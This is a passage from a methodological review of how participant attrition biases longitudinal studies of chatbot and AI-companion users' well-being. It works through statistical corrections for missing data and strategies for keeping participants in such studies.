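Yet use at the first wave had no significant direct link to well-being a year later (for intensity, β = −0.03, 95% CI −0.13 to 0.06; other measures gave similar results). The study's evidence of harm concerns people who kept up their use. Intensive users at the first wave tended to still be intensive users at the second, and those who used it intensively at the second wave had lower well-being than their earlier well-being would suggest (β = −0.08). Multiplying the coefficients for these two links gives an indirect association of about −0.03, which is statistically significant but very small.

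The result for disclosure was similar. For companionship, the indirect association was significant when a language model classified people's descriptions of their relationships with chatbots, but not when people stated their purposes directly.

People who used chatbots more at the second wave also spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the researchers accounted for time with others, the association between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant. They interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human contact.

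The study can't show that chatbot use displaced time with other people, because the researchers asked about that time only at the second wave and so don't know whether it had fallen for anyone. Loneliness over the winter could have led someone to see fewer people, talk to chatbots more and feel worse, all in the weeks before the survey.

As a check, the researchers replaced second-wave use with various weighted combinations of first-wave and second-wave use, to approximate use during the year. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as first-wave use received more weight. This would happen if current mood affected current use, but also if recent use did the most harm.

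### The 108 who stopped

The researchers set intensity, companionship use and disclosure at the second wave to zero for the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. This is a sensible way to keep them in the analysis, but a zero for disclosure is hard to interpret. The disclosure questions are scored from 1 to 7, so a zero is lower than any answer a continuing user could give. They also ask about attitudes, such as whether it is easier to tell personal things to a chatbot, and someone who has given up chatbots may still think so.

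The paper also describes these 108 people both as having stopped using Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots. Anyone who had switched from Character.AI to ChatGPT and confided in it every night would have a score of zero despite being a heavy chatbot user.

People's reasons for stopping could bias the result in either direction. If someone stops because she has found a partner, zero use will be associated with high well-being, and continued use will look harmful by comparison. Continued use will look better than it is if someone stops because the chatbot was making him miserable and he has not yet recovered, since his low well-being will be recorded with zero use.

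When the researchers left out all 108, the significant indirect associations remained and some became stronger. The one for intensity went from −0.03 to −0.06. The direct link between first-wave use and later well-being was still not significant. The main findings therefore don't depend on the zeros. However, the people who stopped are the only ones in the study who could show whether well-being recovers afterwards.

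### Who disappeared from the Character.AI cohort

Heavier users were less likely to return, with odds 37% lower for each standard deviation of intensity at the first wave, holding other characteristics constant. Happier people were also less likely to return, with odds 27% lower for each standard deviation of well-being. Judging by the first wave, these losses made the cohort look less healthy than it is, contrary to the common fear that distressed people leave and make it look healthier.

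The strongest predictor of whether people returned was how many approved tasks they had completed on Prolific, rather than anything to do with AI or mood. Each standard deviation increase in that number doubled the odds of returning.

This makes sense because 59.54% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific at the time of the second survey, and the researchers had no other way to contact them. That leaves about 478 people whom they could reach, of whom 439 replied:

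439 / 478 ≈ 92%

Of the 743 people lost, about 704 had left the platform and about 39 were still there but did not take part. Better reminders or higher payments at the second wave could therefore have recovered very few people. Similarly, few people can have ignored the invitation out of shame about their chatbot use.

A response rate of 92% does not make the remaining sample representative, because people who stay on a paid survey panel for a year differ from people who leave it. People may leave because they have found a full-time job or become too depressed to do small paid tasks. Panels also close the accounts of people they suspect of answering dishonestly, and those accounts would tend to have few approved tasks. If some of the missing participants had only pretended to use Character.AI, losing them would have improved the data.

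The researchers could account for dropout that depended only on first-wave answers, and their models include a Heckman correction, a statistical adjustment for who returned. But they couldn't observe how people's lives changed after the first wave. The study would exaggerate the harm if heavy users whose lives improved were especially likely to leave Prolific, because those who stayed would be doing worse than heavy users in general, and it would understate the harm if heavy users who got worse were especially likely to leave.

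Either bias could matter because the associations are small and 63% of the cohort is missing. Among those who returned, the association between intensity at the second wave and well-being was −0.08. An association of about +0.05 among the missing would bring the whole cohort's figure to zero.

### Did well-being fall?

The study's published averages seem to show that Character.AI users became less happy over the year. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on the seven-point scale, and agreement with a statement about belonging to a community fell from 4.50 to 3.82. Across all six statements, average well-being fell by 0.38 points, from 4.79 to 4.40.

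But the first averages come from all 1,182 people and the second from the 439 who returned. Happier people were less likely to return, so the average would have fallen even if nobody had changed. A rough estimate from the model of who returned is that the 439 started out 0.2 to 0.3 points below the average of everyone who enrolled, which would account for more than half of the fall. The rest could be a real decline or the result of other differences between those who left and those who stayed. For instance, single people were more likely to return, and they may have been less happy to begin with.

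Average daily time on Character.AI also fell between the waves, but heavier users were less likely to return, so the same problem affects this apparent decline. Measuring change in either well-being or use requires comparing the second answers of the 439 people who answered both times with their own first answers. The study's main models do this for well-being by adjusting for each person's earlier score, so the changed sample does not by itself produce their results.

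### When the less engaged leave

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited people who already used Replika or Character.AI and asked them to talk once a week to a plain chatbot they had built. After each session, participants rated it on 22 measures, including how engaged they felt and how attached they were to it. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth. People who were less engaged with the chatbot were more likely to withdraw, and Hwang and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the effects they found on attachment and engagement.

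Attrition could have biased the study's main result over time. In the second week, participants rated the new chatbot well below their own companion on most measures. By the fourth week the gap had narrowed, and the researchers concluded that people were coming to see the new chatbot as they saw their own companion. But the average gap would also have narrowed if people who disliked the new chatbot had left the study.

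Departures probably explain only part of the narrowing gap in ratings. The gap in engagement shrank from 0.70 points in the second week to 0.28 in the fourth, while the number of participants fell from 95 to 84. Even if the 11 missing people had rated the new chatbot two points below their own companion, a large difference on a seven-point scale, losing them would have narrowed the gap by about 0.17 points, less than half of the change.

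The studies' designs help explain their opposite dropout patterns. To stay in the study by Hwang and colleagues, people had to keep using the chatbot, so anyone who tired of it had a reason to leave. Character.AI users could give up the app and still answer a survey about it a year later, as 108 of them did. Whether they received the survey depended mostly on Prolific. A researcher planning a new cohort therefore can't assume that heavy users will be either more or less likely to drop out.

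A third study lost people who may have been especially vulnerable. A year after the five-week trial of 2024, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up its 149 participants with a survey, and 114 of them (76.5%) answered. The 35 who did not were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. The study therefore kept 87% of the people without a reported condition but only 68% of those with one.

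The second survey measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. Problematic use was higher among people who had reported stronger motives for using AI a year earlier (to escape problems, find company, be entertained or get things done), with β = 0.37 for all motives combined. The 35 people who left had not differed detectably from the others in their motives or earlier dependence on AI. That is somewhat reassuring, but with so few people lost, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

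Seven of the 114 people who returned (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of the scale for problematic use. If none of the 35 missing people would have scored that high, the rate among all 149 would be 4.7%. If all of them would have, it would be 28%. Neither extreme is likely, but when a harm is this uncommon, a few cases among the missing people can change the rate considerably. If they were three times as likely as the others to score above the midpoint, the true rate would be about 9%.

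The losses may also have affected the study's only significant finding about personal characteristics, that older people had more problematic use. Only three of the people who returned were 25 or under. If young people with problematic use were especially likely to leave, such use would seem to increase with age. The study can't test this because it measured problematic use only at the end.

### Retention and the length of a study

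Longer studies usually lose more people, but length explains little of the variation among studies of AI users.

| Study | Duration | Participants at start | Participants at end | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 183 | 155 | 85% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 110 | 84 | 76% |
| Huang and colleagues | About half a year | 5,057 | 3,843 | 76% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Under 7 months | 19,099 | 3,109 | 16% |
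| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 | 979 | 46% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | About 12 months | 149 | 114 | 77% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. The Folk and Dunn figure is the share of people who answered all four surveys, out of everyone who answered at least one. It rises to 67% if people who skipped one survey count as retained. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* started with people who had already completed five weeks of research, so the least committed had probably dropped out before the count began.

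Even so, the two largest differences are hard to explain by counting. The study by Perlis and colleagues lost five sixths of its participants, while the much smaller *Early Signals* study lost a quarter over about twice as long. *Early Signals* also kept twice as large a share of its participants as the Character.AI study did over about the same period, although both recruited through Prolific.

Some long-running studies of other subjects, including the British Doctors Study, have kept far more of their participants for far longer. The Dunedin Study, which has followed about a thousand people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, assessed 94% of its surviving members at age 45. These studies have better retention than most, since cohorts tend to become famous partly because they kept their participants, but they show that heavy losses are not inevitable when researchers follow people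 for decades.

Slow harms take more than a year to study, and a cohort can lose many more people after the first year. If the Character.AI cohort kept losing people at its first-year rate, about 160 of the original 1,182 would remain after two years and about 60 after three. These estimates may be too low, because losses often slow once the people with the weakest ties to a study have left. But even if nobody else left, the 439 people remaining after the first year would be too few to detect a small shift in loneliness.

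## Statistical corrections for lost participants and what they assume

No statistical method can recover the answers of the 743 people who left the Character.AI cohort, so most corrections rely on assumptions about those people. The simplest methods assume that leaving had little to do with unrecorded harm, others let researchers suppose that it did, and the last assumes nothing. Weaker assumptions are easier to believe but leave a wider range of possible results.

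### Analysing only the people who stayed

In a *complete-case analysis*, researchers drop everyone with a missing answer and analyse the rest. In a cohort, they might fit

loneliness at the end = *a* + *b* × AI use at the start + *c* × loneliness at the start

to the people who returned. This method has a poor reputation, but Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, show that it is often adequate. The estimate of *b* is unbiased if, among people with the same AI use and loneliness at the start, the chance of returning does not depend on loneliness at the end. Losing more heavy users than light users would not by itself bias *b*.

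An odds ratio also stays unbiased when leaving depends only on the outcome. According to Hughes and colleagues, this holds for a plain yes-or-no event, such as self-harm, but not when researchers create the outcome by cutting a scale in two and the chance of leaving depends on the full score. If researchers count everyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed, for example, they put people who score 11 and 24 in the same category, though those who score 24 may be much less likely to reply.

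Complete-case analysis fails when something outside the equation affects both dropout and the outcome. Suppose people who had become lonelier by the middle of the year were less likely to answer at the end. Adding the mid-year score to the equation would correct for this dropout, but if AI use had caused the loneliness, it would also remove part of the harm from the estimate. Weighting and imputation both let researchers use the mid-year score to correct for dropout without adding it to the equation.

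*When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data*, a guide for randomised trials, suggests as a rule of thumb that complete-case analysis can be used instead of imputation if less than about 5% of the data are missing and it is implausible that the very sick or the very well dropped out of one group in particular. All cohorts of AI users so far have been missing well over 5% of their data.

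### Weighting the people who stayed

Researchers can use weights to correct for attrition, as they do for confounding. They weight each person who returns by one divided by that person's probability of returning, which they estimate from earlier answers. Suppose 1,000 people who talk to an AI assistant for company join a cohort, and 200 of them are lonely at the start. A year later, half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others are depressed, or 180 people in total (18%). But only a quarter of the lonely people answer the second survey, compared with three quarters of the others.

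| At the first wave | Joined | Returned | Weight | Depressed returners, if depression did not affect leaving | Depressed returners, if depression made people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200 | 50 | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Not lonely | 800 | 600 | 1.33 | 60 | 24 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 650 | | 85 (13.1%) | 34 (5.2%) |

If depression did not affect leaving, the weighted number of depressed people is

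25 × 4 + 60 × 1.33 ≈ 180

which is the correct 18%. The last column shows what happens if people who became depressed during the year were less likely to reply than people who had been equally lonely at the start. The researchers still see 50 of 200 lonely people and 600 of 800 others return, so they calculate the same weights. This time they get

10 × 4 + 24 × 1.33 ≈ 72

or 7.2%, less than half the true share. Each lonely person who returns stands in for three who left, but those three were more often depressed. Nothing in the researchers' data would reveal the error.

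More waves make such an error less likely, because researchers can update the probabilities as people's answers change. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* sets out the calculation for people who never come back once they have left. The probability of reaching a wave is the product of the probabilities of answering each wave up to then, given that the person had answered the one before. Nora's loneliness score had jumped to 47 before she stopped replying. If people with her history had a 90% chance of answering the second wave, an 80% chance of then answering the third and a 40% chance of then answering the fourth, their chance of reaching the fourth would be

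0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29

and those who did reach it would count as about 3.5 people each. Weights like these reduce precision. In the example with 1,000 people, the 650 who returned provide about as much information about an average as 536 people with equal weights would.

Researchers use weights for several purposes, so a "weighted" analysis does not necessarily correct for attrition. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, the weights made the sample resemble the American population in race and ethnicity, age, gender, education, region and type of area. In a follow-up survey, such weights would help correct for a disproportionate loss of young people, but not of lonely people, because loneliness is not one of these characteristics.

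### Filling in the missing answers

*Multiple imputation* fills in each missing answer several times, so that the spread of the guesses reflects how uncertain they are. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, explain the steps, which look like this for a missing loneliness score:

1. Among people who have a score, fit an equation that predicts it from everything else on record.
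2. Shift the coefficients of that equation at random, by amounts that reflect their uncertainty.
3. For each person without a score, draw one at random from the range that the shifted equation predicts.
4. Repeat the last two steps to make *M* completed copies of the data.
5. Run the planned analysis on every copy and combine the results.

If several variables have gaps, the software works through them in turn, and goes round several times before it saves a copy.

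The combined estimate is the average across the copies. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is

*W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

where *W* is the average variance within a copy and *B* is the variance of the estimates between copies. Suppose five copies give 0.10, 0.14, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 for the association between AI use and later loneliness, each with a standard error of 0.05. The combined estimate is 0.12, *W* is 0.0025 and *B* is 0.001. The total variance is 0.0037, so the standard error is 0.061. A researcher who had filled in the scores only once would have reported 0.05, as if the guesses were real answers.

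Austin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of copies, *M*, should be at least the percentage of people with missing data, which would mean 84 copies for the emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues. They also advise using later measurements to fill in earlier ones. If Nora missed September but answered the following March, her March score would help predict her missing September score.

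Some versions of the method copy a real score from someone with a similar predicted score instead of drawing a new one. This keeps filled-in scores within the scale, but if no one who came back scored above 60, no filled-in score can exceed 60.

Multiple imputation does little for a cohort with only two waves. Hughes and colleagues explain that when only the outcome is missing, and researchers have no relevant information beyond the variables in their equation, participants without an outcome add no information about the equation's coefficients. Imputation would then probably produce larger standard errors than a complete-case analysis without reducing bias. It becomes useful when researchers have other information about the missing answers. Hughes and colleagues mention studies that used national exam results at age 16 as a proxy for missing IQ scores at 15. A mid-year survey could serve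 the same purpose for loneliness.

Weighting requires only an equation that predicts who returned, while imputation requires one that predicts the missing answers. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) say in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* that imputation generally gives more precise results, but that a poor equation of either kind can cause serious bias when a lot of data are missing. Researchers can combine the two methods so that the result is right if either equation is right. In a cohort where some people skip questions and others miss whole surveys, they can also impute the occasional skipped answers and use weights for the missed surveys.

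*Full-information maximum likelihood* reaches much the same result without filling anything in. Researchers search for the averages, spreads and coefficients that make all the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each person contributes the probability of whatever they answered:

both waves: probability of the first score × probability of the second, given the first

first wave only: probability of the first score

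Suppose a cohort's average loneliness at the first wave was 40, but the people who later returned had averaged only 38. Their second scores average 39, and each extra point at the first wave predicts 0.7 points at the second. The estimate for the whole cohort at the second wave is

39 + 0.7 × (40 − 38) = 40.4

The best estimate is that loneliness rose slightly, but comparing only the two averages, 40 and 39, would suggest that it fell.

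Zhao and colleagues used this method in their deactivation trial, and a separate analysis with weights gave similar estimates. This agreement makes an error in either calculation less likely. But both methods assume that the data are missing at random, so both estimates could be biased if that assumption is wrong.

### The Heckman correction for Character.AI users

Heckman's selection model allows leaving to depend on things that nobody recorded. It consists of two equations:

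well-being = recorded influences + unrecorded influences

tendency to return = recorded influences + unrecorded influences

A person returns if the second total is above zero. The unrecorded influences in the two equations may be correlated, for example if losing a job makes people both unhappy and unlikely to reply.

The model uses people who returned against the odds. If someone's recorded answers gave her only a 10% chance of returning and she returned anyway, she must have had an unusually strong unrecorded reason. If such reasons go with higher well-being, unlikely returners will be happier than their earlier answers suggest. Researchers measure how strong the reason must have been with the *inverse Mills ratio*, λ. It is the height of the normal curve at the person's predicted tendency to return, divided by the probability of returning. It is 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance and 0.19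 for someone with a 90% chance. Researchers then fit

well-being = recorded influences + *k* × λ

to the people who returned. If *k* is zero, there is no sign that unrecorded reasons for returning were related to well-being.

The model assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a bell-shaped distribution, which researchers cannot check for people who left. It also needs a variable that affects whether participants return but does not affect the outcome. *Heckman imputation models for binary or continuous MNAR outcomes and MAR predictors* explains that if the same variables appear in both equations, λ almost repeats what the well-being equation already contains, and the estimates can be badly wrong. According to *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, plausible variables of this kind "can be elusive".

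In the Character.AI cohort, the equation for returning includes the number of tasks people had already had approved on Prolific, but the equations for well-being leave it out. Approvals predicted returning. The choice is also sensible because most people were lost when they stopped using Prolific, and approvals indicate how settled they had been there. Having completed 2,000 small tasks instead of 200 seems unlikely to change someone's well-being over the following year, once the analysis adjusts for how happy they were at the start.

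However, people who do thousands of small online tasks may be short of money, out of work or at home all day, and any of these can affect later well-being. Adjusting for well-being at the start accounts only for the effects these circumstances have already had by then.

*Living with AI Companions* may have this problem. For well-being, the coefficient of λ was close to zero (in the model for intensity of use, 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.09). For time spent with other people in person, it was clearly positive, between 0.15 and 0.18. Among people who returned, those who had been less likely to do so spent more time with others. Unrecorded reasons for returning might explain this. Approvals might also explain it, if people who do fewer online tasks see more of their friends, and in that case approvals would be unsuitable for that equation. The equation also leaves out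 well-being at the first wave. Happier people were less likely to return and probably see more people, which could produce the same coefficient.

Besides approvals, each well-being equation leaves out two of the three measures of chatbot engagement, all of which are in the equation for returning. The equations for companionship and self-disclosure therefore omit how intensively people used chatbots at the first wave, which strongly predicted leaving and which the researchers suspect lowers well-being. This probably had little effect on the estimates, because early intensity had almost no direct link with later well-being, but it is harder to defend than leaving out approvals.

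Approvals were a reasonable choice from the data available. But the near-zero coefficient for well-being is weak evidence that unrecorded reasons for leaving did not matter, because two errors could have cancelled out. If unhappy people tended to leave, those who returned despite being unlikely to would be happier than expected. If people with few approvals were also likely to have a worse year for other reasons, that would move the coefficient back towards zero.

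The standard model also assumes that the unrecorded influences are related in the same way for everyone. A single *k* cannot describe the pattern of loss that would best hide a harm, in which heavy users leave when they get worse and light users do not.

The most convincing variables for this purpose are those assigned at random. In *Early Stimulation and Nutrition*, a study of young children, some interviewers lost more families than others. The researchers had assigned interviewers to towns at random, and other people tested the children, so which interviewer a family had should not have affected the child's scores. Researchers who can still reach a cohort of AI users could offer a random half of them a larger payment for the second survey.

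Selection models can work well with a suitable variable. *Heckman-type selection models to obtain unbiased estimates with missing measures outcome* found that missing birth weights in Côte d'Ivoire were related to unrecorded traits of the mothers. A Heckman model generally seemed to account for this, but the other imputation models could not remove the bias.

### How much worse the missing would have to be

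Researchers who don't trust any single assumption about the people who left can try several. A *pattern-mixture model* describes the people who stayed and the people who left separately, then combines them:

average for everyone = share who stayed × their average + share who left × their average

The later depression scores of people who left the study are unknown. Researchers can set them to what those people's earlier answers predict plus an amount δ. Setting δ to zero assumes that the data are missing at random, while setting it to 2 assumes that the people who left were two points more depressed than their earlier answers predicted. In a *tipping-point analysis*, researchers raise δ until the conclusion changes, then ask whether a δ that large is believable.

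In the emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues, depression scores changed by 0.18 points less among frequent AI users than among other people, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. Suppose that frequent users and others returned at the same rate, and that the published estimate is right if the data are missing at random. The difference in the whole sample is then

−0.18 + 0.837 × (δ for frequent users − δ for others)

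because 83.7% of people were missing.

| δ for missing frequent users | δ for missing others | Difference in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | −1.9 |

If depression made frequent users and others leave to the same degree, the comparison would not change, however many people left. But if the missing frequent users were only about 1.1 points more depressed than predicted, and the missing others were as predicted, frequent use would be associated with a statistically significant worsening. A gap of that size is not far-fetched, since it is roughly the difference between daily users and non-users in the 2025 survey, although it would have to develop within seven months. For the average harm to reach five points, the size that matters clinically, the missing frequent users would have to be more than six points worse than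 predicted. So even after losing five sixths of its participants, the study is decent evidence against a large average harm, but it is weak evidence against a small one.

The data do not show which δ is realistic. *Heckman-type selection models to obtain unbiased estimates with missing measures outcome* makes the same point and concludes that shifting imputed values is most useful for showing how sensitive a result is. People who skip a survey and later return could offer some guidance. If they are two points more depressed than expected when they return, a δ of 2 would not be an extreme assumption for people who never return.

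### Bounds that assume nothing

Researchers can also calculate the lowest and highest results that any set of missing answers could produce. Perlis and colleagues had follow-up answers from 3,109 of 19,099 people. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 20% of those who returned were depressed, or about 622 people. If none of the missing 15,990 were depressed, the share in the whole sample would be

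622 / 19,099 ≈ 3%

If all of them were, it would be

(622 + 15,990) / 19,099 ≈ 87%

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of participants who are missing, here about 84 percentage points. Recruiting ten times as many people would not narrow the gap if the same share dropped out.

Bounds are even less useful for comparing two groups. The trial guide recommends a *best-worst case* analysis, in which everyone missing from one group did well and everyone missing from the other did badly, followed by the reverse. If 20% of returning frequent users and 20% of returning others were depressed, the true difference could lie anywhere from 84 points in favour of AI use to 84 points against it. When both groups lose the same share *m*, the bounds can exclude zero only if the observed difference is larger than

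*m* / (1 − *m*)

If a study found that depression was ten percentage points more common among heavy users, losing 9% of each group would be enough for the worst-case bounds on that difference to include zero. If half of each group left, the bounds would include zero whatever difference the study observed.

These bounds show how much of a conclusion rests on assumptions, but they are rarely decisive because they give absurd possibilities, such as all 15,990 missing people being depressed, the same weight as likely ones. If researchers assume that the missing people were at least as likely to be depressed as those who returned, and at most twice as likely, the range narrows to between 20% and 37%. Even the lower limit is open to question, because happier members of the Character.AI cohort were more likely to leave.

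When very few people are missing, bounds can be narrow enough to answer a question. In the British Doctors Study, the upper and lower bounds on the share of the followed men who had died would be less than one percentage point apart.

### How much loss is too much

Some evidence reviewers set a limit on attrition. *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for selenium*, a European food safety assessment, uses a checklist under which losses above 20% in each group count as unacceptably large unless the researchers have dealt with them adequately. Every year-long study of AI users so far has lost more than 20% of its participants. But losses are also acceptable under the checklist if they are unlikely to be related to both exposure and outcome, which is a better test than the 20% limit.

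A simulation by Gustavson, von Soest and colleagues (2012), in *Attrition and generalizability in longitudinal studies*, shows why. They created 500 sets of data on 1,000 people for each of many patterns of leaving. In one series, the true association between a risk factor and a later outcome was 0.10. They varied how strongly each of the two affected people's tendency to leave, on a scale where 0.40 is a medium to large effect, and then analysed only the people who stayed. These are the average associations they found:

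| What affected leaving | 30% left | 50% left | 70% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The outcome (0.40) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Both (0.20 each) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Both (0.40 each) | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In simulated studies, losing 70% of participants barely weakened the association when leaving depended only on the outcome, but losing 30% eliminated it when leaving depended strongly on both the exposure and the outcome. Higher losses still made studies less precise. When participants left at random, 76% of the studies found a significant association after losing 30% of participants, but only 44% did after losing 70%.

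Larger associations are harder for dropout to hide. When the true association was 0.30, the simulation's worst dropout pattern still produced an estimate of 0.13. The associations in the Character.AI cohort are below 0.10, small enough for the dropout pattern to determine the result.

Losing participants distorted averages much more than associations. When half the people left and the outcome had a weak effect on leaving (0.10), just 54% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average. A cohort that loses many participants is therefore a poor source for the percentage of AI users who are dependent or depressed, even if its comparison of heavy and light users is sound.

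Gustavson and colleagues recommend imputation or maximum likelihood to reduce the bias that remains in associations. Neither would have helped in the situation they simulated, because only the outcome was missing and there were no other variables. Hughes and colleagues say that imputation offers no benefit in this case.

The same researchers also examined a real cohort of 913 Norwegian mothers, which lost 56% of its members over 15 years. Mothers with less education were more likely to leave, but distress at the start made no detectable difference. The starting correlations between distress and 15 other characteristics were also similar in mothers who later left and those who stayed, differing by 0.04 on average. These findings are reassuring about who left, but they don't show what happened to those mothers afterwards.

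The mothers who left in the first year were also more sociable than the rest, with 45% higher odds of leaving for each standard deviation of sociability. Most cohort studies of AI users have lasted about a year, so a similar pattern could leave them with participants who are less sociable than the people who enrolled, which matters in a study of loneliness.

The effect of attrition has varied in other cohorts. In *Attrition in the European Child Cohort IDEFICS/I.Family*, restricting the first-wave analysis to children who came to the first follow-up changed few of the associations. Restricting it to those who came to the second changed some by more than 10%, possibly because some subgroups had become very small. *The impact of attrition on the representativeness of cohort studies* cites a review of ten longitudinal studies in which attrition biased health measures especially in adult and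 older cohorts, and not necessarily in younger ones.

The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* quotes an example from HIV treatment programmes. Doctors judge how far the infection has advanced by the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, and lower counts are worse. In programmes that actively traced patients, those who were lost had started with a median count of 115, close to the 123 of those who stayed. In programmes that did not trace patients, the median starting counts were 64 for those who were lost and 123 for those who stayed. Analysing only the patients who stayed in the programmes without tracing would have missed many of the sickest.

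The attrition rate alone therefore does not show whether a study is valid. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 heavy users of an AI companion become severely dependent, and that 50 people leave, including 15 of the dependent users. Retention is 95%, better than in any cohort of AI users so far, but the researchers will find five cases among 950 people, or 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. The European checklist notes that the potential for bias grows with the number of missing people relative to the number of people who have the outcome. Here 50 people are missing and only five cases remain. A high retention rate is therefore less reassuring when the harm is rarer.

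## Keeping participants, and following them through records and logs

Researchers who lose fewer participants have to assume less about the missing ones. Psychiatric News (2026) reports that ABCD, the American study of child development, has kept 95% of its 11,880 children more than seven years after the last one enrolled. Few studies have retention that high, but most have much higher retention than the cohorts of AI users. *Retention strategies in longitudinal cohort studies* (Teague, Youssef and colleagues, 2018) examined 143 health cohorts, which had kept an average of 73.5% of participants over an average of 4.3 years.

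### Payment, reminders and easier questionnaires

Payment is the retention method with the best evidence, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. *A systematic review of the effect of retention methods* (Booker, Harding and Benzeval, 2011) covered 28 cohort studies, 11 of which had run such trials. Offering everyone an incentive, or a larger one, raised retention by 2 to 13 percentage points. Gifts made no difference in two studies. In one American trial, a $2 bill brought back more people than a $5 cheque, perhaps because $2 bills are a novelty or because cashing a small cheque is a nuisance.

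Booker and colleagues found that reminder letters added an average of 12 percentage points to response rates, reminder calls 5, and sending the questionnaire again 12. These figures are likely to be too high, since they mostly count everyone who replied after a reminder, including people who would have replied late anyway. Teague and colleagues found that cohorts using reminders and similar follow-up methods lost an additional 10% of their participants. This is probably reverse causality, as with the doctors who gave up smoking because they were ill, since researchers send more reminders when people aren't replying.

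Making it easier to take part seems to help. In the review by Teague and colleagues, cohorts that reduced the burden on participants, for example by offering several ways to answer, kept 10% more of them. This too is only an association, since well-funded studies may both reduce the burden and keep more participants for other reasons. Booker and colleagues found that studies using face-to-face interviews gained 24 percentage points by offering other places and ways to answer, while postal studies gained only 3 from telephone interviews with people who had not replied.

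Nine of the 11 trials tested incentives, so there is little experimental evidence on shorter questionnaires. There is still a good case for using one as a last resort, because somebody who ignores a twenty-minute survey may answer the three-question loneliness scale by text message. The researchers would then have an outcome they would otherwise have had to guess.

Teague and colleagues found no association between the number of retention methods a cohort used and its retention rate. *Participant retention practices in longitudinal clinical research studies with high retention rates* reports interviews with the teams behind 19 studies that had kept at least 80% of their participants for a year or more. The teams were persistent and adapted their approach to individual participants. We can't tell which of these habits mattered without interviews at studies that lost people, but they all take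 staff time. In the ABCD Study's *Compiled Responses to Request for Public Comments on ABCD* (2026), one respondent estimates that tasks such as scheduling and reminders, which software could largely do, take up the equivalent of a full-time employee. Another found that $100 for seven hours satisfied teenagers but not adults who had to miss work or pay a babysitter.

Researchers can also recruit new people partway through, which survey researchers call a *refreshment sample*. Suppose half of a cohort returns after two years with an average loneliness score of 39, and a fresh sample of the same population averages 42. The missing half must then average about 45:

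0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 45 = 42

Adding a fresh sample only works if that sample is representative, and some of the people who would have left the cohort will also refuse to join the new sample. For a study of Character.AI users, the researchers would have to find people who had used it two years earlier, including those who had since stopped. The newcomers would also have no scores from before they started using AI. One of the ABCD respondents proposes recruiting more people on lower incomes, whom the study has found hardest to keep, and accepts that data from their earlier years would be missing.

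### Why work platforms lose people

People join Prolific to earn money from small tasks, and many leave when they find something better to do. If researchers can reach participants only through the platform, they lose anyone who leaves it. Most of the people missing from the Character.AI cohort were lost this way. Two of the cohorts in the review by Teague and colleagues came from online panels. One kept 52% of its 2,009 members over a year and the other kept 47%.

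Studies lose more participants when researchers also want chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* started with 2,884 experienced Prolific workers, of whom 767 donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers later went back to those 767 people, they received histories from 425, or 15% of the original 2,884.

Researchers could recruit a cohort through Prolific and still keep in touch with its members if the platform's rules let them ask for an email address, a phone number and the name of a relative who could help find the person later. Some people would refuse because they would only describe their relationship with a chatbot anonymously. But the researchers would learn about these refusals on the first day, when they still had those people's answers.

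### Following people who no longer answer

Nora stopped replying in September of the second year. Whether researchers can still learn anything about her depends on what she agreed to when she joined.

| Source | What it could show about Nora now | What it would miss | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Prescriptions, diagnoses, hospital admissions, death | Loneliness, dependence, distress she takes to no doctor | People who refuse access or move abroad |
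| Company logs | How much she uses the assistant, and for what | How she feels, and her use of other companies' systems | People who refuse access, and users of companies that don't cooperate |
| Donated chats | Nothing after her last donation | The same as company logs | Private people, and everyone who has stopped answering |
| An established cohort | Her answers, if it had kept her | Details of her conversations | People the cohort had already lost |

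Health records are the best source on severe harms. If people consent at the first wave, researchers can find out about a psychiatric admission in the fourth year even if the patient has ignored every survey since the first. Researchers can also use records to test the assumptions behind their statistical corrections. Suppose that among people with similar earlier answers, 4% of those who stayed in the study later started antidepressants, compared with 8% of those who left. Researchers would then know that the people who left were doing worse than predicted, and would have some basis for choosing δ, the amount by which to shift the imputed scores of those who left.

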